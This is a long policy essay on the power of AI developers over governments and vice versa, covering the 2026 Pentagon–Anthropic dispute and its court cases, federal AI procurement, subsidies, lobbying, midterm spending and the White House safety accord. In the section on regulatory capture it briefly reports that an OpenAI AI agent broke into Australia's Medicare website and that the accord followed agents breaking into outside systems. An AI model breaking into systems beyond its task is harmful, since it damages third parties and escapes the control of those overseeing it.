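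So HHS could probably have left Claude, as one of its agencies had started to do, but preferred to avoid the disruption. This is good evidence of a switching cost, but not a large one. HHS describes the contract as a stopgap and plans a competition that more than one supplier can win. If several developers bid and take over some of Claude's work, the October decision will look like a convenient delay. Tillipman will have been right if only Anthropic has a realistic chance because HHS has written its requirements around the product it already uses.

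Even then, Anthropic would not necessarily have political power over HHS. A supplier that is hard to replace can charge more, but it would gain political power only if officials gave it something else, such as a softer rule on AI in medicine, because they were afraid of losing the service. Nothing in the HHS case suggests that this has happened.

Rising prices would be another sign of dependence, but only if agencies kept paying them when an equally good product was cheaper. Google's extension provides a test. Until the end of February 2027, agencies that pay for ChatGPT or Claude by the token could use Gemini for almost nothing. Those that stay must either think ChatGPT or Claude is much better for their work or find switching too much trouble. The usage data GSA collects could help it tell which. For example, the data would show whether agencies move simple tasks, which any leading model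 could do, to Gemini.

The loss of skill inside government is harder to measure. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* says many agencies already buy AI without the expertise to judge a supplier's claims or prices. FedRAMP, the GSA program that checks the security of cloud services, says it has "an absolute minimum of support staff". It relies heavily on outside assessors paid by the companies they assess. GSA told ProPublica that the program's oversight is now stronger, and denied that paying assessors this way creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards.

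Suppliers are filling some of the gap in expertise. OpenAI offers agencies training, buying advice and estimates of how much ChatGPT they will use. This helps offices with no specialists, but an agency that relies on OpenAI for these estimates is badly placed to question them. It would be safer to get that advice from GSA or another independent body.

Agencies may also lose the ability to do the work without AI. Georgia's Department of Revenue now digitizes a tax form in 15 minutes instead of up to two weeks, according to OpenAI. An interruption in service would be a nuisance if the department still had staff who knew the old process, but without them it would need another AI product immediately, at whatever price it could get. An agency could test for this dependence by having one office work without its usual AI assistant for a week and recording which tasks its staff could no longer finish.

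## Who prevails when an AI company and a government disagree?

In 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) banned Claude, the AI model it relied on most, because Anthropic would not let the military use it for every purpose the law allows. The department then had to learn to work without it. Court records make this the best-documented conflict so far between a government and a frontier AI developer.

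### From a $200 million contract to a ban

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. The department had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

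That fall, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

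On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government typically reserves that label for foreign adversaries, as Brandi Vincent (2026) explains in DefenseScoop. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the department would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in one case and as essential in the other.

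Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

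Even then, the two sides kept negotiating. On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic was hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in California and one in Washington, because the Department of War had relied on two different laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the Washington case.

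| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on the military's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March 26: the judge blocked the government's measures | April 8: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: the measures were unlawful | September 25: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |

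In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties on social media before officials wrote a four-page justification, in which they complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the department had installed it. The company cannot alter an installed model, switch it off or see what the military types into it.

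Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether it would work when needed.

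Lin had considered similar evidence and gave it little weight. In the incident she examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the overseas operation.

At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability helped to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, and the department replaced Claude with other such models.

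Lin's account of the government's motives is more convincing because it explains why the department kept negotiating with a company it called a threat. But Katsas's concern about trust doesn't depend on those motives. An installed model soon becomes outdated, and the department must then accept a new one whose training it did not control. It can test the new model first, but tests may miss a restriction that matters only in rare situations.

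The department can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request and warned that the panel's ruling would let any administration punish a company that falls out of favor. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), a legal analyst predicts that the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

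### Did the government or Anthropic win?

Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the military can do with AI, because one supplier's refusal constrains a government only if its competitors refuse too. Hegseth's clause applies to the department's other AI suppliers, so officials who want a model for autonomous weapons can ask one of them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers still sell to the military.

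Supporters of the department also think it deserved to win. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This resembles Cotra's worry about armed forces that depend on one company. Michael said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to the restrictions. But Anthropic had stated its limits in advance, the department had worked under them for two years, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

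Anthropic kept the two restrictions that mattered most to it, and the government did not manage to force it to hand over Claude. The contract it lost was worth at most $100 million a year, or only about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Hegseth's wider ban was much more dangerous to Anthropic. The company told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers had asked how the measures would affect them. Lin blocked the ban within a month. Anthropic has grown since then, but with a court's protection, so its growth is weak evidence that it could survive a government that was free to drive away its customers.

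### What the removal shows about dependence

On March 5, the department ordered its branches to remove Claude within 180 days, or by September 1. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, so the removal took about seven months instead of six. Work on Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military analyze intelligence and find targets, had moved months before the rest.

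Seven months is quick for an organization this large but a long time during a war. The United States was in a military conflict when the department issued its ban, and the department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months despite calling it a risk. The department had time to find alternatives because the model was installed on systems Anthropic could not control. If Anthropic had been running a live service that it could cut off in March, the military would have had to replace Claude at once.

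Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He also said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster, though he is not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official attributed this to government systems lacking AI agents and email access, so it doesn't show that the replacement models are worse.

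The department could leave Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold models that were nearly as good. Being embedded in military systems protected Anthropic for a few months, but the government returned to negotiate because Anthropic had a better model, Mythos. In April, weeks after the ban, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use it, and Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials. A company that was both deeply embedded and far ahead would have much more leverage than Anthropic had in 2026.

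### Starlink, Unit 8200 and the International Criminal Court

Since 2022, Ukraine's army has depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats toward the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink was not available, and asked Musk to switch it on, but he refused. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, but SpaceX disputed the report.

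Musk himself decided not to switch on Starlink for a Ukrainian attack in Crimea because he feared it would escalate the war. The US government had not told him to refuse. He later pointed to American sanctions on Crimea and said he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to switch Starlink on, but he received none. A businessman decided a military question partly because the US government, which had authority over him, had left it to him. In 2023, the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service, which gave American officials more say over how it worked.

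In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had ordered a review after the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its Azure cloud. Microsoft's executives made the decision after pressure from journalists, employees and investors, and there is no sign that a government told them to.

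The effect on Unit 8200 was probably small. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also continued its other work for the Israeli military. Like the Pentagon, Unit 8200 lost time and convenience but kept most of its freedom to act, because it could turn to a competitor.

In February 2025, the Trump administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

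It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court cut off Khan's email. Either way, the sanctions exposed Microsoft, as an American company, to legal penalties for serving him, so the US government was behind the decision even if it never mentioned his email. In October 2025, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product.

### Dependence on a company and its home government

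The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that international networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because new members gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

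One of Farrell and Newman's examples is SWIFT, the Belgian organization that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman stress that a state needs both a hub within its reach and laws and agencies that let officials give the hub orders.

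The United States has both in AI. The June 2026 order that cut off the European Union's cybersecurity agency from Mythos had a chokepoint effect, even though the stated reason was a security concern.

AI assistants could also produce a panopticon effect because they hold private conversations and officials' unfinished work. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American investigators with a suitable legal order obtain data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without France's agreement.

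A country without its own frontier developer has to worry about both the company and the company's home government, and it may not know which of them it is dealing with. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink if it did not sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report, but Ukraine could not rely on his denial, because Washington can give SpaceX orders.

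Buying from several American developers, roughly as the Pentagon now does, gives France or Brazil less protection, because a single US order could stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from serving foreigners. Open-weight models avoid this problem, but the best ones are Chinese, which raises other security concerns, and running them at scale usually requires chips designed in the United States.

Other countries also depend on the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. In principle, the Dutch government could gain leverage by restricting ASML's sales. But the machines contain American technology, and American pressure has already helped to persuade the Dutch government to restrict sales to China. An indispensable company gives a country little leverage if a more powerful state can influence what that company sells.

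Using a chokepoint also encourages other countries to look for ways around it. The court's move to openDesk is a small example. But a frontier model is much harder to replace than office software, so most countries will probably depend on foreign AI for years even if they start building alternatives now.

### How China controls its AI companies

China's government can halt a company's plans, as it did with the share sale by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. It also supervises AI developers more routinely. Under rules from 2023, developers must submit many public chatbots for a security assessment and ensure that their answers uphold "core socialist values". State-backed funds own small stakes in important subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. These "golden shares", often only 1%, can give officials a board seat and a say over content.

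A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work. Unlike Anthropic, a Chinese developer that refused to help with surveillance would therefore be unlikely to win a ruling that officials had punished it unlawfully for speaking out, and the public might never hear of the dispute.

Even China's government does not always get what it wants from AI companies. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Technical problems with those chips delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

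The government also needs private companies to keep investing. In February 2025, after years of government pressure on the technology industry, Xi Jinping met its leaders, including Alibaba's Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, and promised to support private business. This looks like a limited form of the structural power that Lindblom described. China's leaders could easily overrule any of these people, but still wanted their companies to hire staff and develop new technology.

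### Would the US government take over its AI companies?

Some people expect the United States government to take much more control of American AI developers, and think this is more likely than a company overpowering the government. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that some kind of government project would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would not leave such powerful military technology to start-ups once they understood it, especially if China was close behind.

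A government can control an AI company without owning it. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argue that the US government is more likely to combine partial measures. It could, for example, impose security rules, require government approval for some decisions or tie a company to military contracts.

The events of 2026 support this prediction. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms, and in June officials took two models off the market by sending a letter. They also obtained promises about future models without buying any shares. Full nationalization would be far more expensive because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic's market value alone is more than the United States spends on defense in a year. Anthropic's engineers could also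 resign after a takeover.

The government has gone further in wartime. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before, and the government ran them until 1920. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but Congress had not authorized the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A president who wanted to take over AI developers would therefore have a much better chance in court with Congress's support.

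A government takeover would remove the danger of a private company overruling the state, but the company could no longer refuse the state's demands. Because Anthropic was free to argue with the Pentagon, the public learned that the department would not accept a ban on using Claude for mass surveillance. If the department had owned Claude, an official could have lifted the restriction with an internal order. Engineers could still have objected, but secrecy rules might have kept them from telling anyone outside the department.

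Some people who worry about powerful AI companies also oppose merging them into a government project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 essay from Forethought, concludes that centralizing development would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate power. A president already commands the armed forces, and control of the best AI would remove some of the practical limits on that power.

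The argument for public control is that voters can replace a president but not Amodei or Sam Altman. Congress can also investigate a public agency and withhold its budget. These checks would be valuable, but they could be weak in a secret military project whose details few members of Congress knew. The September ruling on Anthropic also suggests that some judges will defer to the executive when it cites national security. A government takeover would be safer if Congress decided in advance who could give the AI orders, which orders it must refuse, and who outside the executive could inspect its records.

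Partial government control has its own risks because officials can exercise it through threats and private negotiations, without asking Congress for new powers. A company that fears losing its license may agree to demands that the government could not legally impose. Anthropic could challenge its treatment in court because Trump and Hegseth had announced it publicly and put much of their reasoning in writing. If a company gave in quietly, judges and voters would have much less to examine.

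If the US government nationalized AI developers, countries that buy American AI would depend on it more directly. A private developer loses money when it cuts off a foreign customer, so it has some reason to resist an order to do so. A government that owned the developer would accept that loss more readily if it wanted something from the other country.

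## Do subsidies and lobbying let AI companies shape their own rules?

The US government gives AI companies help as well as orders. Since 2025, it has offered the industry federal land, faster permits, tax breaks and loans, and has bought shares in some of its suppliers. Officials can pressure companies by threatening to withdraw this help, but they may also become reluctant to regulate companies whose success the government has paid for.

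Industrial policy can entrench the leading companies even if nobody means to favor them. If a tax credit covers 35% of the cost of a data center, a company that can finance a $10 billion project gets $3.5 billion, while a company that can borrow only $100 million gets $35 million. The officials who arranged the credit will want the larger project to succeed, and may oppose a safety rule that would delay it. Once a region's jobs and a new power plant depend on the project, the company's failure would hurt the government too. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge the company less interest, which gives it another advantage over smaller competitors.

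Subsidies can also help small developers, most of whom rent their computing power. If subsidies lead cloud companies to build more data centers, rental prices should fall for everyone. The effect on competition therefore depends on what the government pays for and what conditions it attaches.

### Federal support for the AI industry

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. It also issued orders to fast-track data centers and promote exports of American AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The table lists the main federal measures, some of which are older than the plan.

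| Measure | Amount | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate data centers (White House announcement, January 2025) | $500 billion planned over four years, from private investors | OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank |
| Faster federal permits (July 2025) | No set amount; mainly for projects of $500 million or more | Large cloud companies and developers |
| Leases at four Energy Department sites (July 2025) | No set amount | Companies that can finance a data center and its power supply |
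| Grants for chip factories (CHIPS and Science Act, 2022) | $39 billion | Intel, TSMC, Micron, Samsung |
| Tax credit for chip factories (increase passed in July 2025) | 35% of the investment, up from 25%, for property that enters use after 2025 | The same chipmakers |
| Purchase of Intel shares (August 2025) | $8.9 billion for about 10% of the company | Intel |
| Loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island (November 2025) | $1 billion | Constellation Energy, and Microsoft, which will buy the power |

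Trump announced Stargate beside the leaders of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank and promised to help it get electricity. The money is private, so Stargate is not a subsidy, but the announcement tied his reputation to a project built around one AI developer.

The permit order is the best example of help for companies that can already build large data centers, because a start-up with a small one wouldn't normally qualify. The threshold may also exist because the largest projects tend to face the longest reviews. None of the money in the table goes directly to an AI developer, so OpenAI and Anthropic gain only if chips and electricity become cheaper or easier to get.

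The government can also gain a financial interest in its own decisions. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25% of the money going to the government. The Commerce Department decides whether such sales are safe, so the government makes money when it approves them. Dario Amodei argued publicly against selling advanced chips to China, but Nvidia got the decision it wanted.

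### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to borrow money for AI chips. A guarantee can save the borrower money even if the government never pays anything. If it cut the interest rate on a $100 billion loan from 9% to 5% (invented figures), the borrower would save $4 billion a year. Taxpayers could owe up to $100 billion if the borrower failed.

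Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word "backstop" had muddied her point. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers.

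But OpenAI had already asked the White House for other help in an October 27 letter, which proposed extending the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and to makers of servers and grid equipment. The letter also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. Altman distinguished loan guarantees for American chip factories, which OpenAI had discussed with officials, from guarantees for OpenAI itself. That distinction is fair, but the tax credit would have greatly reduced the cost of the data centers OpenAI planned to use.

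Sacks's argument works if one developer fails because its competitors have better products, but it is weaker if demand for AI falls and several developers get into trouble together, as banks did in 2008. By then, OpenAI alone had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years, so its losses would spread to many suppliers and lenders.

Past bailouts also suggest that political connections matter. In *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (2006), Mara Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell studied 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries. Governments were more likely to rescue these companies than similar ones without connections, and the connected companies performed worse after a rescue than other rescued companies. A promise of no bailout made while investors are still eager to lend may not hold once they stop lending.

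### Where subsidies could reduce concentration

Subsidies can make the AI supply chain less concentrated, but mostly at stages where AI developers don't operate. On the concentration index that Akimitsu uses, a monopoly scores 10,000. AI models and cloud computing score low, while chip packaging and lithography score very high. The fast memory that sits beside an AI chip scores 4,174, because three companies make all of it. One company supplies about 86% of AI chips, and Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips.

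For minerals, the index measures countries' shares of production. Gallium, a metal that some chips require, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. The danger is losing that supply, because a higher price would hardly matter. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost (an invented figure), tripling its price would raise that cost by only 0.2%. But without gallium, a manufacturer couldn't make the chip at all. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

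Industrial policy can achieve the most where a country dominates a mineral's supply because of the factories it has built rather than its geology. To separate the two causes, Akimitsu compares how concentrated each mineral's reserves, mining and refining are among countries.

| Mineral | Reserves | Production | Refining | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | None reported, because it is a trace in common ores | 9,804 | Production is itself a refining step | Recover it at existing alumina plants |
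| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | Build refineries in other countries |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | Use less, recycle and stockpile |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | Stockpile while slowly building mines and refineries |

China processes 93% of the world's graphite but holds only 32% of the reserves. Private investors hesitate to build refineries elsewhere because Chinese producers could cut their prices until a new refinery closed. Akimitsu therefore recommends that governments guarantee purchases or a minimum price. The United States did this for rare earths in July 2025, when the Defense Department bought $400 million of shares in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

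This kind of industrial policy would make AI companies less dependent on China without giving any of them an advantage over American competitors. Help for data centers, by contrast, supports a stage where competition is already fairly strong. Akimitsu's low score for AI models is uncertain because it is based on usage on OpenRouter, whose customers can switch models much more easily than most AI customers can.

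Targeted subsidies can help an economy grow and still leave a few companies too powerful. Akimitsu cites research on South Korea's support for heavy industry in the 1970s, which raised output for decades after the subsidies ended. The program also favored a few family-owned conglomerates, which have had great political influence in South Korea ever since.

### How regulatory capture could happen

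Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the regulated industry more than the public. Influence alone is not capture, because officials need technical advice and a company's advice may be good. Proving capture requires showing that a company's influence made a rule worse for the public, which is hard when people disagree about what a good rule would be.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts most often mentioned six ways companies influence policy.

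| Route | Interviews that mentioned it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials think about |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials and propose wording for laws |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or hire researchers who might otherwise criticize them |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials know about their products |
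| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence how journalists cover the industry |

The numbers reflect which routes 17 people had noticed and don't measure which routes work best. Some routes were easy to see in 2026. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that Amodei gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks the day before the White House safety accord. This is advocacy, but it isn't necessarily against the public interest.

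OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia is a more worrying example, because it involved control of information. The company learned in August that one of its AI agents had broken into the website of Medicare, the country's public health system. Görgen reports that it didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, and then through a public mailbox. If regulators depend on companies to report accidents, they can't tell how often accidents happen.

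The experts mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Sacks, by contrast, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow protect those companies. But the California law on frontier models that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 is a poor example, because most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

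### Lobbying budgets

AI developers spend very little on federal lobbying for companies of their size. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes *Financial Times* reporting. Anthropic's spending equals about half an hour of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Google spent about $6.5 million over the same six months, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But the specialist developers are catching up. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). The industry's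 spending jumped again in the third quarter as the prospect of regulation grew, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

A company with a small lobbying budget may still have a lot of influence. An official who needs Anthropic to explain how its model works will take the company's call whether or not it has hired a lobbyist. It is therefore more useful to judge companies by what they get from government, as Zingales advises, than to compare their lobbying budgets.

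### What AI money achieved in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their leaders have spent far more on elections. They gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

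*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two opposing networks that supply most of the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

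| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

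The figures for the last three races are from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White puts AI spending on Graham lower, at nearly $4.1 million.

These results don't prove that AI money was useless. Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), so several of the losing Republicans might have lost anyway. For the same reason, Evans's defeat in Colorado is weak evidence that Public First's money worked.

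A super PAC can also make its record look better by backing candidates who were certain to win. Campaign Legal Center thinks the AI industry is copying the methods of cryptocurrency companies. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that those companies' main super PAC network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. This spending may still earn the goodwill of people who will vote on AI bills.

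The New York primary was the industry's most expensive fight. Leading the Future wanted to defeat Bores, who had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law setting safety rules for frontier models. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Other legislators may still hesitate to propose AI rules after seeing $8 million spent against Bores. Election results wouldn't show this effect, but it could be more valuable to Leading the Future than the seat.

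The spending also brought publicity. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. If Culpepper is right that business loses power when voters pay attention, campaign spending this large can defeat its own purpose. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In October, even Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

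The Intercept found that Leading the Future made some of its spending less visible by sending more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Amodei, Brockman, Musk and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House safety accord with Trump. The same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the accord's name follows that order.

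The accord says that companies should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
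3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for breaking it but did not say what they would be. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose penalties.

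Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interprets as treating the job as finished. Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Görgen thinks Trump turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy just after their AI agents had broken into outside systems. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports reactions from other critics, who want binding rules.

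The accord could still make companies more careful. A board that an auditor has warned can't later tell shareholders it knew nothing, and a company that publicly promises an audit but doesn't hold one might face a claim that it misled customers. But if an auditor found a danger to the public and the board ignored it, the public might never know. This is the accord's most serious weakness. Requiring companies to send the reports to a government agency would largely fix it.

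Congress could make the four layers mandatory, but on the day of the signing Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a private standards body since July. Görgen reports that it would launch by early 2027 and help decide how companies report incidents. Lawmakers often copy existing industry standards because it saves them work, so the companies could shape a future law through technical decisions that few voters will notice. Culpepper would expect companies to get the rules they want this way.

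But the companies don't control federal policy. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed. Ten days later, his administration ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users.

### State laws, local votes and Congress

The industry has repeatedly failed to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, encouraged by calls from OpenAI, Google and Meta for national rules to override those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on judges and on how badly states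 need the money.

California has kept its law on frontier models, and in September 2026 it added a system for independent audits of AI. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, but Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

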